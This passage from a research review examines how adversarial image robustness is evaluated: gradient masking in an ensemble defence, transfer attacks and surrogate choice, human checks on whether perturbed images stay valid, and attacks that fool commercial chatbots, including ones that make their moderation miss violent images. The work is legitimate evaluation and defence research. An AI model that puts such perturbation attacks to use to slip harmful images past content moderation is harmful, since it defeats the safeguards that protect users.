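The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test images, so sampling error alone could move the 71.9% by about 8 points either way. The researchers also report lower figures for the combined networks after AutoAttack's second stage, 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and 37.3% on CIFAR-100. The gap probably comes from randomness, because they define adversarial accuracy by feeding the attacked images back into the network, where fresh noise may restore a correct answer.

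The voting idea depends on attacks failing to transfer between layers of the same network. In the same experiments, attacks on one layer didn't transfer to distant layers, but each layer's classifier fell to 0% accuracy when the researchers attacked that layer directly. These results leave open whether a single perturbation can fool enough classifiers at once to change the vote.

Three months later, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), by Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, reported that it could. They diagnosed gradient masking partly through a transfer attack, in which perturbations computed on a copy of the defence without CrossMax fooled the full defence more often than a direct attack did. CrossMax makes a direct attack harder because the median passes on the gradient of only one voter at a time, and the voter it selects keeps changing as the image changes.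 According to the first version of their paper, adaptive attacks then reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

That first version contained an error, which Fort (2025) explained in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each limited to 8/255, but it measured the limit from the previous round's perturbed image instead of the original. The total change reached about 16/255 after two rounds, 24/255 after three and as much as 160/255 after 20. A model's mistakes on images changed by 160/255 don't show how robust it is to changes of 8/255. Zhang confirmed the fault, and Tramèr publicly called it "an unfortunate mistake".

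In the corrected version, which enforces the budget, the attacks reduce accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Fort notes that the critics attacked a simple public demonstration of the defence, and reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger, 54-layer version. The two results concern different models, so they don't conflict, and Fort's figure is only an upper bound. The defence retains some robustness, but the evidence no longer supports ranking it at the top of the leaderboard.

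Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked for accidental gradient masking. In one test, they replaced the last step of CrossMax with an ordinary average, and accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They reasoned that accuracy would have collapsed if that step had been masking the gradients. But the test left the noise, the random shifts and the two subtractions in place, so it could rule out only the last step as a source of masking.

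### What recognisable gradients show

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial attacks usually look meaningful to people will also be robust. Attacks with a budget of 128/255 turned a pear into two apples by adding an edge down the middle, and gave a cloud the dark outline of a snowy mountain. Attacks that started from plain grey produced recognisable objects. In the two examples they compared across models, an ordinary ResNet-152 also gave the intended label to images made by attacking the defence, but only the ResNet-152 gave the intended label to images made by attacking the ResNet-152.

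The re-evaluation is strong evidence against the general claim, because the same defence had recognisable gradients but still made errors on most images at 8/255. Robust models tend to have recognisable gradients, but having them doesn't show that a model is robust.

A toy model shows how attacks on a classifier can look meaningful even when the classifier isn't robust. Let the classifier's score for "dog" be $x_1$, which measures something visible, plus a term that drops from 0 to −10 when a faint measurement $x_2$ passes 0.03. At $x_2 = 0$, the gradient points entirely along $x_1$, so an attack that follows it makes large, meaningful changes to the picture. Increasing $x_2$ by just over 0.03 would lower the score more, but the attack misses this change because the gradient has no $x_2$ component.

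The defence's design may also make its gradients smoother regardless of what the network has learned. If shrinking an image to 4 by 4 pixels averages each 8-by-8 block, the gradient for one coarse pixel spreads evenly over the 64 original pixels in that block, which builds broad patterns into the gradient. The researchers' other experiments support this explanation. They attacked seven ordinary, non-robust pretrained classifiers together, using a perturbation built from components at every resolution, and again got recognisable pictures.

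Recognisable gradients show that the model responds to patterns people can recognise, at least along the directions the attack follows. This is useful for understanding the model or generating images, but it doesn't limit how the model behaves along directions the attack never tries.

Fort's reply raises the possibility that some successful attacks aren't errors. At a lecture in Lausanne, Fort showed the audience two images, each perturbed by at most 8/255, along with a short list of labels. Most people called the perturbed house a road and the perturbed sea a mountain, as the model did. Two selected images can't show how common this is, but counting such cases as errors would make measured robustness too low.

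### Choosing the surrogate

A transfer test can serve two purposes, and each calls for a different surrogate. To find as many of a model's errors as possible, the evaluator should start with the most similar surrogate available, as Carlini and colleagues advise, and make perturbed images that it misclassifies with high confidence. For a defended model, the surrogate may be the same network with the suspicious component removed, as in the attack on CrossMax. Uesato and colleagues warn that even this can fail. If a defence transforms the image first, its weaknesses may not overlap with those of the network without the transformation.

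To estimate the risk from attackers who lack access to the target model, the evaluator should use surrogates those attackers could plausibly obtain. Using the surrogate that best matches the target would exaggerate this risk.

When a transfer test uses only one surrogate, one victim can look more robust than another just because its architecture is less like the surrogate's. A vision transformer resisted Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 perturbations better than VGG-16 did, but this may be because it is less like a ResNet-50 rather than more robust. A fair comparison needs at least one surrogate from each victim's architecture family.

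The DUMB framework of Alecci and colleagues varies whether the surrogate and victim models match in image source, architecture and class balance, which gives eight conditions. Reporting all eight shows how quickly an attack weakens as the attacker knows less. The fully matched condition alone covers only the unusual case of an attacker whose surrogate matches the victim on all three factors.

Attacks transfer better between models with the same pretraining, and an attacker can download any public network that a victim model was built from. An evaluator should therefore treat such a model as partly exposed.

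Attacks built on more surrogate models usually transfer better, but the gain is smaller when the victim model was trained on different data. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) trained a perturbation generator on three classifiers instead of one. Targeted success rose by an average of 10% on ImageNet classes the generator had not seen, but by only 5% on classifiers trained on fine-grained datasets. This is consistent with the idea that adding similar surrogates strengthens patterns from their shared dataset along with more general ones.

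A failed transfer attack also needs a control. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking a similar model without the defence. If the same perturbations fail there too, the attack was weak, and its failure on the defended model is not evidence of robustness.

### Why several models are not independent safeguards

Comparing three models' answers is a less reliable way to catch attacks when the models share weaknesses. Suppose an attack fools each model on 30% of images. If the failures were independent, it would fool all three on only $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, of images. Now suppose instead that a shared weakness makes all three models fail on 25% of images, and that each also fails independently on 6.7% of the rest. All three then fail together on about 25% of images, more than nine times as often, but testing the models one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference because each still fails on 30%.

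An attacker can make the dependence worse by optimising one perturbation against all three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started ten ResNet-18s from ImageNet weights and trained them further on CIFAR-10. Under attack at 8/255, accuracy fell to about 0% whether they averaged the ten models' scores or took the median, although shifting the median requires changing about half of the scores. Choosing a model at random for each image doesn't necessarily help. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* found that standard projected gradient descent was extremely effective against randomised ensembles of ordinarily trained networks, because it found perturbations that fooled every member. The researchers attributed this to the members' shared architecture.

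In the same study, a randomised ensemble of diverse models withstood the simple attack, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to slightly below the average robust accuracy of its members. The diversity had mostly made errors harder to find. Using different architectures, data sources and pretraining may still reduce shared errors, but an evaluator has to measure the joint failure rate by attacking the whole system.

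### What an evaluator should report

Carlini and colleagues start from the principle that a defence should withstand an attacker who knows how it works, because designs are hard to keep secret. A transfer test alone doesn't meet this standard, so the evaluator should report it beside an adaptive white-box attack and explain how that attack deals with each part of the defence. A useful report would also include:

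- the budget, what the attacker knows, and whether the attack is targeted
- accuracy on unperturbed images, the number of test images and the sampling error
- each surrogate's architecture, training method, data and pretraining, and any overlap with the victim
- success on the surrogates, on an undefended control and with random noise of the same size
- each attack's own result, and the share of images on which every attack fails
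- any images on which a transfer attack succeeds and the white-box attack fails
- the largest change in the final saved images, measured from the originals
- the code and the trained weights

The evaluator should repeat the test at increasing budgets until the white-box attack always succeeds. Fort and Lakshminarayanan perturbed a photograph of a turtle towards "a cannon" and showed it to four commercial models. At 20/255, all four still described a turtle. At 30/255, three described a cannon, and the fourth did so only at 70/255. A single test at 20/255 would have made all four look equally safe.

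If a model classifies 64% of images correctly under transferred perturbations, it fails on at least 36% of images within the same perturbation budget. The 64% is therefore an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, and calling the model "64% robust" would present that bound as an estimate.

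## When does a perturbed image stop being a fair test?

A perturbed image is a fair test only if its original label is still right, and standard robustness scores are based on the assumption that it is. If an attack turns a photograph of a horse into something people would call a dog, the model loses a point for answering "dog" and gains one for answering "horse", even though "dog" now matches what people see.

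### A label that never changes

Robust accuracy compares the model's answer on each perturbed image $x+\delta$ with the label $y$ of the original image $x$. This is fair only if people would also label $x+\delta$ as $y$ for every perturbation $\delta$ within the budget. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) state this assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. In their notation, the condition is $\mathcal{O}(x+\delta) = y$, where $\mathcal{O}(x)$ is the label people would give an image $x$, or a separate symbol if they can't label it.

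A single limit on perturbation size can't suit every image, because some photographs are closer than others to an image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, then made a random perturbation of the same total length, which was imperceptible. A model should react to the first change and ignore the second, but a limit on length allows both or neither. They also proved that no simple distance measure will solve this. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify images perfectly by giving each new one the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

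The assumption that people still see the same object in a perturbed image is probably safest for weak models, because attacks on robust models have to alter shapes that people also use to recognise objects. As defences improve, the images that still fool models are therefore more likely to look like a different object to people too.

### What people saw when a record-setting model failed

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how often this happens on CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained network reached a then-record 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, misclassifying the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images.

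Three members of the research team labelled those 2,629 perturbed images, choosing from the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 was a fourth labeller. The three people also labelled the unperturbed versions, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the perturbed ones.

The researchers counted a perturbed image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer. The researchers call these images deceptive. They call the rest, which showed no clear object, ambiguous.

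| | All images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, on average (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The estimates for people assume that they would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. Nobody checked this.

Invalid images therefore explain part of the network's poor score, but 72% of its failures were on images that passed the test. Even after the correction, the network scored 17 percentage points below people.

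The rule for validity is lenient. If an image looks equally like a horse and a dog, and each labeller picks one of the two at random, at least two of the four will pick "horse" 69% of the time. Including GPT-4 could only reduce the number of invalid images, because its label gave each image another chance to get two correct ones. But the rule didn't require that people recognise the unperturbed photograph. The network misclassified about 632 of the test images before any attack, and some of those are probably hard for people too.

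Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted trends to networks of many sizes, trained on different amounts and qualities of data. From these trends, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, close to the 90.46% they estimated for people. They see this as a sign that invalid images set the limit. The match is suggestive, but the human figure depends on which network the attack targeted, and attacks on a more robust network might confuse people more often. The figure also doesn't measure people's own robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the network rather than the labellers.

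Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark, but the resulting 79.49% could be too high. An invalid image shows only that one perturbation was unfair. Another perturbation of the same photograph, also within 8/255, might fool the network while leaving a horse that anyone would recognise, and AutoAttack is not designed to favour such images. They also call for attacks that produce only valid images, which would address this problem.

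A fixed list of removed images also favours the network that produced it. All 727 were failures of that network, so removing them takes away none of its correct answers. Suppose a second network also gets 7,371 images right under attack, including 300 of the 727. The two networks tie on the full benchmark, but on the shortened one the second gets only 7,071 out of 9,273 right, or 76.3%.

### When people see a change and the model does not

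Tramèr and colleagues studied the opposite failure, in which a perturbation changes the label people give but not the model's answer. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because recognizing them was the only vision task on which models had become robust to large perturbations. For each of 100 digits, their program, which doesn't use a model, searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then made the original as much like that image as the perturbation limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

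Forty people then labelled the altered digits, which were mixed with unaltered ones. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Largest change per pixel (scale from 0 to 1) | Automatic changes that succeeded | Changes by hand that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One of the tested networks was mathematically proven to give the original label on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered images with changes within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even on images that people now label differently.

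Training for robustness made this failure more common. When people gave a digit a new label after changes within a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network gave that new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained with the same budget never did. Tramèr and colleagues think that robust networks rely on features that are too stable. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST, and still does after changes of 0.4, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8.

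A change of 0.4 is 102/255, far larger than the budgets used for photographs, so these rates don't apply to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. However, Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Sharif and colleagues in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Bartoldson and colleagues could not have detected this failure at 8/255, because they labelled only the images that the network got wrong.

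### Correcting a score

A hypothetical test shows how the two failures affect a score. An evaluator attacks a model on 100 images and keeps the last perturbed version of each, even when the attack failed. Several people then label all 100 perturbed images without seeing the originals.

| What people see | Model gives the original label | Model gives another label |
|---|---|---|
| The original class | 66 | 20 |
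| A different class | 3 | 6 |
| No agreed class | 1 | 4 |

On the six images in the second row of the last column, the model's new answer is the same as people's.

The model gave the original label to 70 of the 100 images, so its standard score is 70%. Removing its ten failures on invalid images, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, raises the score to 70/90, or 77.8%. Four of its 70 successes were also on invalid images, and removing those too gives 66/86, or 76.7%.

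Another option is to score the model against people's new labels and exclude only the five images without one. The model then gains credit for the six images on which it agreed with people and loses credit for the three on which it missed the change, so it scores 72/95, or 75.8%.

All three corrections raise the score by 6 to 8 points. But if a second search found a valid perturbation that fools the model on each of the ten images with invalid failures, the score under the first correction would fall back to 70/100. The evaluator should therefore attack those images again before removing them.

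### Who judges whether a chatbot was fooled?

Validity is harder to check when the victim model describes an image in words, because someone has to decide whether the description counts as an error. Liu and colleagues, whose attacks on image classifiers improved with more surrogates, used two measures for commercial chatbots, both of which rely on a GPT model to read the chatbot's description.

The first measure asks whether the description states that the target object is present, and whether it mentions noise, low quality or modification. An attack succeeds only if the answers are yes and no. The second measure asks only whether the description mentions the target. Success rates with a budget of 8/255 were about 10% higher under the second measure. These are some of its results:

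| Victim model | "Cat", 8/255 | "Cat", 16/255 | "Car", 8/255 | "Car", 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 99% | 22% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 91% | 18% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 92% | 16% | 50% |

The first measure is meant to exclude visibly corrupted images, but it can do so only if the victim model's description mentions the corruption. A chatbot that leaves heavy grain out of its description will look easier to fool than one that mentions it. The second measure would count "a dog, with a faint cat-like pattern in the grass" as a success, although this may be an accurate description. Neither measure checks whether the description still mentions the original object, and neither involves asking people what they see.

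Liu and colleagues write that, from 16/255 upwards, the original image stops having an effect and the attack becomes a way of generating images. If so, GPT-4o would have been right to answer "cat", and 99% would not be an error rate. The original's effect can't literally disappear at 16/255, where no pixel value changes by more than about 6% of the full range, but only human labels could show how much of the original people still notice.

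These chatbots are several generations old, but newer ones are also vulnerable. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimised perturbations on three CLIP models, using their later layers as well as the final one. They had the attacked model describe both the perturbed image and the picture it was meant to imitate. A language model then rated the similarity of the descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counted as a success.

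| Victim model | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 40.0% | 63.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.0% | 67.0% | 80.9% |
| Average of six commercial models | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

These rates aren't comparable with Liu and colleagues' because the measure is different. The judge seems to reject unrelated descriptions, since one older attack scored only 0.6% on average across ten commercial models. But a description that mentions both the original and the target might still pass. More reasoning didn't reliably protect the victim models. The attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

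Two other tests by Nie and colleagues depend less on a judge's standard for similarity. In one, they asked six chatbots questions about the original photographs, and the attack reduced average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%. In the other, they asked whether photographs contained unsafe material, such as violence. The attack cut GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%.

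The chatbots can also leave out the original object. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describe a perturbed image of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

Nie and colleagues judge that their perturbed images keep the overall appearance of the originals, although the perturbations contain outlines of the target when magnified. They are probably right, because perturbations of this size from ordinary networks rarely change what people see. But without human labels, nobody knows how many of the images are ambiguous.

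### An invalid test or a security failure?

Researchers disagree about what to do with ambiguous images. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that an image people can't label has no right answer, so the benchmark should leave it out. Fort makes a similar argument based on the perturbed image of a house that a lecture audience called a road.

The opposing argument starts from what an attacker wants. An attacker might perturb a violent photograph so that it also shows the faint outlines of a kitchen. Viewers may notice something odd, but they still see the violence. If the moderation system reports only a kitchen, the attack has worked, and removing the image from the test as ambiguous would hide the failure the test was meant to find. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' broad definition of an adversarial example as any input on which the model and people disagree, however it was made.

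Much of this dispute is about what the test asks the model to do.

| What people see | If the model must give one label | If the model must detect the original object |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original | Answering with the target is an error | Missing the original is an error |
| Both | There may be no single right answer | Missing the original is an error |
| Only the target | The target is the right answer | There is no longer an original to detect |
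| Neither | There is no right answer | There is no longer an original to detect |

The two positions conflict in the second row, where the security argument seems stronger for chatbots and moderation systems. These systems can mention two things, so they should not leave out one that is in plain view. For a classifier that has to choose one of ten labels for a 32-by-32-pixel image, excluding the image is fairer. The rule used by Bartoldson and colleagues already leans towards the security position, because it kept an image in the test if even one person confidently recognised the original.

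An image in the third row may be a fair result for the model and still be dangerous. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that attackers can use robust networks to make images that mislead people.

Excluding invalid images also wouldn't make every weak defence strong. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) show perturbed images from their attacks on Fort's defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, the corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. Some of the perturbations look meaningful, including one that turned a cat into a dog, but others don't. Neither they nor Fort counted how many images had changed class for people. If 28% of the failures were invalid, the share that Bartoldson and colleagues found for their network, removing them would raise the defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 11% to about 15%.

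### What human labelling can decide

Human labelling can show whether people still see the original object, whether they also see the target, and how much they disagree. The labellers should not know the target or the model's answer, and should have as much time as they want. They should be able to choose several labels or none. The evaluator should mix in unperturbed photographs, to identify images that were already hard to label, and copies with random noise as strong as the perturbation, to measure how much confusion noise alone causes.

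The answers people can choose from limit what a test can show. Reznik and colleagues offered two labels for each picture and asked people to mark each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing. They also repeated 30 pictures per person to check for consistency. This method carefully tests which of two classes a picture resembles more, but it can't show whether people would have chosen a third label or none. Fort's audience also chose from a short list.

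The evaluator also needs to decide how much agreement among labellers is enough. Tramèr and colleagues required 70%, but such a threshold is unreliable with few labellers. If 60% of all people would call an image a horse, a panel of ten will reach 70% agreement on "horse" about 38% of the time. The evaluator can avoid treating such an image as settled by reporting the share of votes for each label.

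A small test with people can sometimes show that perturbed images are still a fair test. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested models on photographs from ten ImageNet classes with geometric patterns laid over them. Six people labelled 25 images at each level of difficulty and were more than 93% accurate at every level. The objects were clearly still recognisable, so the models' errors on those images were real.

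Labelling a perturbed image can't show whether another perturbation would fool the model while leaving the original object clearly visible. Testing that requires another attack. Labelling also can't determine whether a moderation system should report one object or two, because that depends on the system's purpose.

Having people judge the images would take a modest amount of time. In the study by Reznik and colleagues, each person judged 168 pictures in about 20 minutes, not counting practice, checks and repeats. At that pace, collecting five judgements on each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would take about 300 sessions, though choosing among ten labels would be slower than choosing between two. For the attacks on chatbots, collecting five judgements on each of 200 images would take about six sessions. If people still recognised the original in 95% of those images, the margin of error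 would be about 3 percentage points.
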